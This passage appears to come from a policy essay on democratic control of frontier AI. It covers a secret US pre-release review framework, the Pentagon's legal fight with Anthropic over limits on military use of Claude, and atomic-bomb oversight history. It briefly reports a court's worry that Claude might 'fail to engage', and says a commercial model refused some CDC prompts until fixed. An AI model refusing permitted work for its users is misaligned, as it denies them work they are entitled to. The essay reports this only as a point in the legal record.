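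De Mooy writes that by early August roughly 100 organisations had access under an approved list, and that the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. A bank with early access can repair its software before criminals have a comparable tool, and a software company can start building products before its rivals. De Mooy calls the list an industrial policy without accountability, and worries that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

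According to government records that surfaced in the autumn, between 25 June and 17 September officials sent laboratories 28 messages, nearly all emails, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The names came from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy. It seems that companies proposed their own customers and officials approved them. Officials sent the first message five weeks before the framework was finished, so they were choosing who got frontier models before they had settled the rules.

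### The public tester goes quiet

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, already tested models, had voluntary agreements with laboratories, and published some of its findings. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on models. Hickok thinks this shows how the secrecy around the NSA's benchmark could spread to work that had been public.

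The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre was no longer publishing research and had no permanent leader. Members of Congress had started asking in August why the reports had ended. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently wanted the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will let politics shape the findings, while others think it could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

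The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

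### Seven pages that the public cannot read

In July the National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that the three companies jointly submitted edits. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal its contents.

Trump's order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers had expected to see details. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them to everyone. In August, the administration was defending its discretion to withhold the framework without calling all of it classified.

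The next day officials went through the framework with companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those who would learn the details. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out developers of open-source models, which anyone can download. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published.

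Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies in federal court in Washington on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them, with no oversight from Congress. The group wanted the unclassified material by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

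Officials had blacked out nearly everything in the first 132 pages, which arrived in mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) learned little from them except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the review and the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

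On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did have to describe each one in an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, summarises:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, under an exemption for properly classified records, and partly as confidential advice.
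- For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order from 24 May that includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. It withheld this too.
- The other 28 records are the messages about trusted partners, which it withheld as classified, as protected by a law on sharing cyber security information, and as confidential business information.

The government had therefore moved from declining to broadcast a document that it did not call classified to claiming that no part of it could safely be released. The change does not prove bad faith, because agencies can classify a record after someone requests it, and the framework may quote the classified threshold. A judge can examine such claims, but as of 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case and the framework was still unpublished. Congress was also uninformed in September, according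 to TechRadar. Officials may have briefed some members in closed session since then, but voters might not hear of it.

### The case for secrecy

The government has a good reason to hide the tests. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A foreign intelligence service that had the full test could also train its own model on it.

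Review before release is reasonable too. De Mooy concedes this at the start of her criticism, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. If a new model can find thousands of unknown flaws, giving hospitals and banks a few weeks' head start could prevent real harm. Their names may need protection as well, because thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to work out where to look for the model. Laboratories would hesitate to lend their most valuable product to officials who could not keep its details confidential.

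The executive can also move faster than Congress, which may matter when models improve within months. The order itself is public, so voters know who signed it and which agencies run the process, which is more than they knew about some past classified programmes.

### The case against it

These reasons justify less secrecy than the government has imposed. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, where officials published the key length at which the rules applied but kept their methods of assessment classified. She suggests something similar for AI. A company would know that it faces review from a public measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, and the tests that followed would be classified. The amount of computing is a crude guide, because developers can improve a model greatly after its main training, but a company can calculate it in advance, and publishing the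 measure reveals almost nothing about the tests to an adversary.

Secrecy seems even harder to justify for the rules of procedure, because publishing them would not help a hacker. Nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them or what happens when they run out. A company that thinks a decision is wrong has no published right to a written explanation or an appeal. De Mooy proposes that a model go on sale at the deadline unless officials name a legal power to hold it back.

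Discretion without published rules also makes favouritism hard to detect. An official could delay one company's model and hurry another's, and both decisions would look the same from outside. No public evidence shows that this has happened in the reviews, but the worry is more than theoretical. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge found in August that the administration's attempts to punish Anthropic in a separate dispute with the Pentagon were unlawful.

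Secrecy may hide a weak process as well as abuse. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned in July that the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if a major developer stayed out, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if the review was too short. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these has happened, so people who want tougher AI regulation have as much reason to ask for the framework as people who want less regulation.

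### What voters and Congress can do about it

The public can learn far more about decisions on released models than about decisions on unreleased ones. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. Customers complained, reporters found the letter and lawyers argued over it within a week. If officials asked a company to hold back a model the public had never heard of, no customer would know to complain. Several companies know more about the framework than voters do, and probably more than most of Congress.

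The law only partly authorises these decisions. Officials need legal authority to compel a company, but they need little to test a model that a company lends them. If companies really do take part by choice, Allen goes too far in writing that the government set up the process without legal authority of any kind. In 2018 Congress passed the export-control law that was later used against Anthropic, but its members were not voting on whether a foreigner could put a question to an AI model. The executive branch decided that the law covered this, at first in a private letter.

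The shutdown also showed that the US government can stop a frontier laboratory within hours, which should reassure anyone who fears that the companies are already beyond control. But in practice only the executive has this power, and other institutions would find it hard to stop the executive. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and the 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, though constitutional claims remain possible. Congress could change either rule or forbid spending on the reviews, but the reviews could begin without its approval of new money because the order relies on existing budgets.

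Voters can punish a president's party at the polls, and the midterm elections were on 3 November, four days after the government refused to release the framework. Voters could judge the refusal if they had heard of it, but they could not judge whether the NSA had set the threshold sensibly, whether officials had picked the right organisations for early access, or whether the evidence against Fable 5 justified taking it away.

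## Who sets the limits on military use, the company or the government?

The June shutdown was the executive branch's second clash with Anthropic in 2026. The first began over a contract in which Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on military use of its models and the Pentagon wanted none beyond the law. The court case that followed made many of the two sides' emails, memos and contract terms public. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin.

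### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill people without a human decision.

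Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these policy limits and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. The limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made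 possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not considered when they wrote the existing law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first implied that the company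 was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

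Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth formally designated the company the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a new contract.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Altman said the agreement reflected similar principles on domestic surveillance and the use of force, and OpenAI tied those principles to existing law and Pentagon policy. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost. Hegseth's January order applied to all suppliers, so any other laboratory seeking a new Pentagon contract would have faced the same clause.

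### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Lawfare traces the older one, Section 3252, to a foreign intelligence service's breach of classified Pentagon networks through a USB drive. Challenges under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

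| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation upheld by two judges to one (25 September 2026) |
| Latest known position | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending in mid-November |

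Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The company showed that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government dropped the claim. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what Michael called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

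Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

However, Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so her ruling did not give Anthropic a right to sell to the department on the company's own terms. She also rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

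The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", and that the restrictions counted as manipulation whatever the company's motive.

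The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and that the company had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

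The rulings conflict only partly, because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's boycott and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from military procurement under the 2018 act. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, and Lin had the better evidence on this. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling the company a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public.

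The majority's evidence that Claude might fail also looks weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. In an incident Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts until the company fixed the problem. Still, a commander does not need proof of bad faith to prefer a supplier with no restrictions. As Lawfare puts it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", so the Pentagon could have acted on that preference by ending the contract.

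Defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of work covered by the designation under the 2018 FASCSA law, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

### What "all lawful uses" leaves open

How much Anthropic's two limits mattered depends on what the law already forbids.

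The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence. But agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. A capable model could build profiles of millions of people from records the government already holds, while human analysts have time to study only a few. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have restricted such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it.

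No American statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, though the laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians with any weapon. The main rule is Pentagon directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for senior officials to review certain systems. It does not require a person to approve every strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In the defence authorisation act of December 2023, Congress required the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. A year later it required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements help inform some legislators about such weapons but set no limits on them.

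A contract for "all lawful uses" would let the Pentagon use Claude in ways that Congress has never clearly approved. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful, perhaps in a classified opinion.

### The case against a private veto

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument. Voters elect the president, but nobody outside Anthropic elects its founders or trustees. If a company can rule out two military uses because of its values, another company could refuse to help defend an ally its chief executive dislikes. Soldiers also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do.

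The Pentagon's best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But an officer who had to call a supplier before using a weapon could fairly describe that requirement as a veto.

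The objection is weak where the law already forbids the use, because the company's limit blocks nothing that officials could lawfully order. It is stronger for autonomous weapons, which Congress has not banned and the Pentagon has a procedure for approving. Even then, a company that declines to sell cannot stop the government from buying from a competitor, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI the same day.

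This answer would fail if one company had a decisive advantage, because no other supplier could provide the same capability, and the company could veto the government's use of force by refusing. A company's right to refuse therefore becomes harder to defend as its lead grows. Congress has already given the president some power over unwilling suppliers through the Defense Production Act, but it is unclear whether that law would let him remove safety limits from an AI model.

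### The case against making policy by contract

A contract negotiation is also a poor place to decide how far a government may watch its citizens or automate killing. Hegseth changed the terms with a memo, and no legislator voted on it. The public learned of the dispute because people familiar with the talks spoke to reporters and both sides argued openly. If Anthropic had quietly agreed, voters might never have known the limits existed.

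The punishment also made other companies less likely to speak up. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. Suppliers are among the few outsiders who know what an agency wants to do with a classified system, so they could raise the kind of fire alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described, but only if they can withstand the consequences.

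However, the Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and removing a limit from a contract does not make an illegal use legal. The dispute therefore matters most for uses that the law permits or does not clearly address, such as AI analysis of data that agencies have bought. For these uses, Anthropic's terms added a restraint that the executive could not remove on its own.

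Anthropic's limits on military use were a weak restraint because the company could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed them and could drop them on its own, as it had dropped its pledge to pause. Citizens who want a lasting limit on surveillance cannot safely rely on a company whose policies they have no vote on.

### Why Congress was mostly absent

Congress has the best claim to settle the matter, because it can pass a law that binds the Pentagon whichever company supplies the AI, and voters can replace its members if they dislike the result. But Congress passes its main defence authorisation act only once a year, while Hegseth gave a three-day ultimatum and completed the formal designation within a week.

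Section 3252 was supposed to give legislators a role by requiring the secretary to tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed no such measures, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California counted this among his violations of the law. The committees therefore knew of the decision but not the full reasons for it. They had modest power to demand an explanation, but Judge Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more information.

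Politics probably explains some of this. Trump's party held both chambers of Congress, and a limit he opposed would have needed two-thirds of each to overcome his veto. Legislators who leave the rules vague can also avoid blame if a weapon kills the wrong people or a ban gets soldiers killed. Secrecy makes it easier to avoid the subject, because most members cannot find out how the military uses Claude or its replacements.

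The courts could not set limits on military use in Congress's place. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit were considering how the government may treat a supplier, and neither had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. If Anthropic wins its rehearing, it may regain access to defence contracts, but the law on both uses will stay the same until Congress changes it.

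## How much democratic control was there over the atomic bomb?

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, is the closest precedent for a democracy's secret effort to gain a decisive weapon. Most members of Congress knew less about the bomb in 1944 than members today know about the Pentagon's use of Claude. People have since proposed new Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power and now AI, a habit that Wellerstein criticised in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). General Leslie Groves, who ran the original project, expressed an early version of the hope for a democratic lead when he predicted, in a memorandum to the Secretary of War (1945), that the bomb would help to win the war and that America would be much safer if it stayed ahead.

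### How officials hid the money

The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). The Constitution allows the government to spend only what Congress has appropriated, but officials did not want to tell Congress about the project. At first they drew on the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and on a fund called "Expediting Production". By 1944 these sources were too small, and officials feared that Germany was ahead.

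In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the atomic bomb project. He brought General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who organised the government's wartime science. In June, Stimson and Bush told four senators. An official telephoned one of them an hour before the meeting and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Seven of Congress's 531 members now knew about the project, or eight by some counts. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who reconstructed the episode, explained in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that the leaders had to hide the money and discourage questions about it. Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates and found no one who had asked about it.

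The leaders held elected office, and both chambers voted for the money, but nearly everyone who voted thought it was for something else. Only a handful of people knowingly approved the bomb, and their colleagues had never asked them to make that decision.

A few members of Congress became suspicious. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into military waste, asked about land near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. Stimson asked him to leave the site alone, and he agreed. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was more stubborn. His dispute with the War Department appears in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) by Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy. By then the project employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion. Patterson had also just declined to answer several questions from another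 House subcommittee.

Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel that he himself did not know the nature of the project, and that it had been indiscreet of Engel to dictate a letter about it to a stenographer. Patterson then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being". Engel and several colleagues eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Engel had some leverage because he could have complained in public, but he could not judge the project from its spending on things like land and roads.

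Officials had a strong reason for secrecy, since a leak might have helped Germany. But Joseph Stalin knew about the bomb through his agents, while almost all of Congress did not. In *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014), Aftergood, a researcher on government secrecy, reports that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. The project's internal history, written in 1944, still concluded that no spy had obtained much, which Aftergood describes as a mistake.

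The original reason for the project also weakened before the bomb was ready. According to the Department of Energy (2010), Allied fears about a German bomb ended in 1944, when an intelligence mission found that Germany had made little progress. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for this reason. Congress could not debate whether the work should continue for another purpose, because it did not know about the original one.

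### What Truman knew

Vice-President Henry Wallace attended a meeting with President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb in October 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Truman succeeded Wallace in January 1945. Roosevelt never told him about the project, and he did not know it existed until Roosevelt died on 12 April, according to the department's short biography, *Harry S. Truman*.

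Soon after Truman became president, Stimson mentioned the bomb to him but did not press the subject. On 24 April, Stimson asked for a meeting "without much further delay" in a letter to Truman (1945). The next day, he and Groves briefed Truman for no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page memo, and recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Time's *Crossing the Moral Threshold* suggests that Stimson and Groves had not hurried to see Truman because they knew all the important choices had already been made.

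The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, had no serving member of Congress. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, the committee met on 1 June with executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. The contractors therefore had a chance to speak that elected legislators did not.

Even Truman may not have understood what he was approving. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman believed this, although the first target was the city of Hiroshima. Most scholars disagree, and Truman may have been consoling himself. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the report that no one was to drop it on Japan "without express authority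 from the President". The rule that only a president can order a nuclear attack began with this restriction on generals.

Voters first heard of the bomb on 6 August 1945, after the attack on Hiroshima. In a Gallup poll that month, 85 per cent of Americans approved of its use. They might well have approved beforehand too, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already been bombed by the time they were asked.

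### The law of 1946

Congress debated the bomb openly after the war. The War Department wanted a powerful commission whose members the president could hardly remove. Truman supported its bill at first but privately withdrew his backing. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, held months of hearings and wrote an alternative, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

The Act put the bomb under an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and every plant able to make enough of it for a weapon. At least once a year, the president had to decide how much of this material to produce and whether to make more bombs. He could also order the commission to hand bombs to the armed forces. Congress had finally authorised the nuclear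 programme in public, but it left the most important decisions to one elected official, the president. Representative Clare Boothe Luce spoke for colleagues who disliked the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared that national security would suffer without them.

The Act also created a new kind of secrecy. Information ordinarily becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but the Act restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons unless the commission cleared it for publication. The worst offences could carry the death penalty. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because a physicist's new idea for a bomb is restricted as soon as she has it, even if she has never worked for the government. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists traces these controls to the Manhattan Project, so Congress made a wartime practice permanent. The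 Act also stopped most sharing with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

The courts have never settled whether the government can restrict private ideas in this way. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case when other publications printed similar material.

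### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The same Act gave Congress an unusually strong overseer. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of each nine from one party. Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which examined the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, describes how it differed from others:

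- All bills mainly about atomic energy went to it, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to both chambers.
- The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so members did not have to guess what to ask for.
- It saw secret data that other committees could not.
- It could hire the experts it wanted and averaged about 20 staff, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

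Unlike Engel, who had known only enough to complain, the committee's members knew enough to argue with the commission. When they disagreed with it, they could also change the law. From 1951, up to three of the committee's senators joined the Senate's appropriations committee when it considered atomic spending. The members usually agreed with each other, and the House and Senate rarely changed their bills.

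Critics say the committee came to promote what it was supposed to oversee. McMahon, its first chairman, is good evidence for this. In late 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, he sent Truman a secret letter urging him to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme, and McMahon wrote that such opponents were so horrified that they had "lost contact with common sense and reality". Truman approved the weapon in January 1950 without a vote in Congress.

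Some members also had local reasons to be enthusiastic. At various times the committee included senators from New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee, the states with the main wartime nuclear sites. Members could stay for as long as their leaders wanted, without giving up a place on another committee. Years of exclusive access gave them expertise, but also a personal stake in the programme's success. Colleagues outside the committee could not see the same evidence, so they had little basis for challenging its judgement.

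Although the committee favoured the programme, it also served the public. McMahon's letter also urged Truman to take the question of the hydrogen bomb to the American people, because New Yorkers were "entitled to know" that a single weapon might destroy their city. In 1957 the committee held public hearings on fallout, the radioactive dust from weapons tests, while the commission was playing down the danger. The committee gave Congress real knowledge of the programme and some power to stop or change it, but it was poorly suited to asking whether the country wanted so many bombs. The House took away the committee's legislative powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year.

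### One person's order

The committee never had a say in whether to launch a weapon. The president alone can order a nuclear attack. He would normally consult advisers, but no law requires him to, and the defence secretary cannot veto the order. He identifies himself with a code, chooses a plan and gives the order to the Pentagon's command centre, which sends it to the crews. Land-based missiles can launch within minutes, and nobody can recall them.

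The usual justification for letting the president alone order a launch is the lack of time. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and a president who wanted to launch before it landed might have less than ten minutes to decide. Congress could not meet in that time. A court would need evidence, a hearing and someone with a right to sue, and American judges usually leave decisions about war to the elected branches. Impeachment would come too late to prevent the deaths.

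The need for speed is a much weaker argument for letting a president start a nuclear war alone. If no attack is under way, Congress could often have days to debate a first strike. Since 2016 Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, two Democratic legislators, have repeatedly proposed a bill that would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Opponents answer that such a law might make an enemy doubt America's promise to defend its allies, and that a president may need to destroy a missile on its launch pad. Congress has not passed the bill.

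Military officers are the remaining check, because they must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have refused one, but that he was unsure what would happen next. In President Richard Nixon's last days in office, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before obeying an unusual order. That may have been wise, but no law gave him this power, and voters did not know he had claimed it.

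### Guardians and monarchs

Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had lost control of decisions about nuclear weapons. He thought the country had moved from democracy to what Plato called guardianship, rule by a few people with superior knowledge. In his view, citizens had neither set the experts' aims on nuclear strategy nor kept a way to take the power back. He also denied that the guardians deserved their power. A physicist may know how many people a bomb would kill, but this doesn't make her better at judging how many deaths a country should risk, and for what. Nor is anyone an expert in all the relevant subjects, from engineering to Soviet politics.

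The public did sometimes change nuclear policy. Protests over fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most tests, which the Senate approved. In 1982, most of the states that held referendums on a nuclear freeze voted for it, and the House passed a freeze resolution the next year. These cases show that Dahl's claim is too strong for slow and visible decisions, such as whether to test bombs or build more missiles. His claim is much harder to rebut for targets and launch orders, which officials kept secret and voters never debated in any detail.

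Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that the Constitution requires two kinds of consent to war. Congress must declare it, and a large population must then agree to fight it, a requirement she connected with the Second Amendment's right to bear arms. Nuclear weapons let a president avoid both, because he can kill millions of people without persuading anyone to enlist. She concluded that the weapons are incompatible with constitutional government and that the country must give them up.

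Few lawyers accept her reading of the Second Amendment, which the Supreme Court treats mainly as a right to self-defence. Presidents have also fought large conventional wars without a declaration, and Congress has funded nuclear forces every year knowing broadly what they are for. Disarmament might leave the United States exposed to countries that kept their bombs. Her point about soldiers is stronger than her constitutional argument. Needing many willing soldiers limits what a commander can do, and Amodei also worries that AI could remove that limit.

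### Where the comparison with AI holds

After 1946 one public agency owned the material and the plants, so Congress could oversee the whole programme through one budget and one committee. Frontier AI has no single owner or budget. In 1944 Stimson had to tell a few legislators about the bomb because he needed their votes to fund it, whereas an AI laboratory can raise money from investors without asking Congress. Private ownership does help the public in one way, because companies sell their models and millions of people can try them. The public had no such experience of the atomic bomb, and Elmer Thomas, one of the senators Stimson briefed, had never heard of fission.

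A bomb was also hard to copy. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and plants before its first test in 1949. An AI model's weights are far easier to copy and use, so an AI lead might be shorter and less decisive than the nuclear monopoly. A government would have to secure the technology by watching chips and data centres rather than by owning a rare metal.

Elections, courts and newspapers kept working in the United States while a few people controlled the nuclear arsenal, because a president cannot use a hydrogen bomb to read his opponents' messages or decide which citizens to investigate. He could use AI for both. The survival of American democracy alongside the bomb is therefore weak evidence that it could survive alongside an equally secret AI capability.

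Some lessons apply to AI despite these differences. A vote for money or broad powers is weak authorisation if most legislators do not know what they are approving because the wording is vague, as with "expediting production" or "all lawful uses". Secrecy can keep a capability hidden from voters even after a rival has learned of it, and this is more likely with AI because it is easy to copy. The Joint Committee showed that legislators can master a secret technology if they have a legal right to information and a capable staff. However, AI affects too many parts of government for one committee to have sole charge of it.

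The argument for giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons applies less easily to AI, because it depends on missiles arriving in half an hour. A cyber attack might demand an equally fast response, but companies and agencies take weeks or months to train a model, sign a contract or decide who gets early access. Congress has time to set rules for those decisions and refuse some of them.

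## What did the Church Committee find, and did the oversight it created work?

Before 1976 Congress had no committee for the intelligence agencies equivalent to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees met CIA officials in private, and some preferred not to ask much. Leverett Saltonstall, one of the senators responsible for overseeing the CIA, said in 1956 that he would rather not know some of what the agency did.

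### How the inquiry came about

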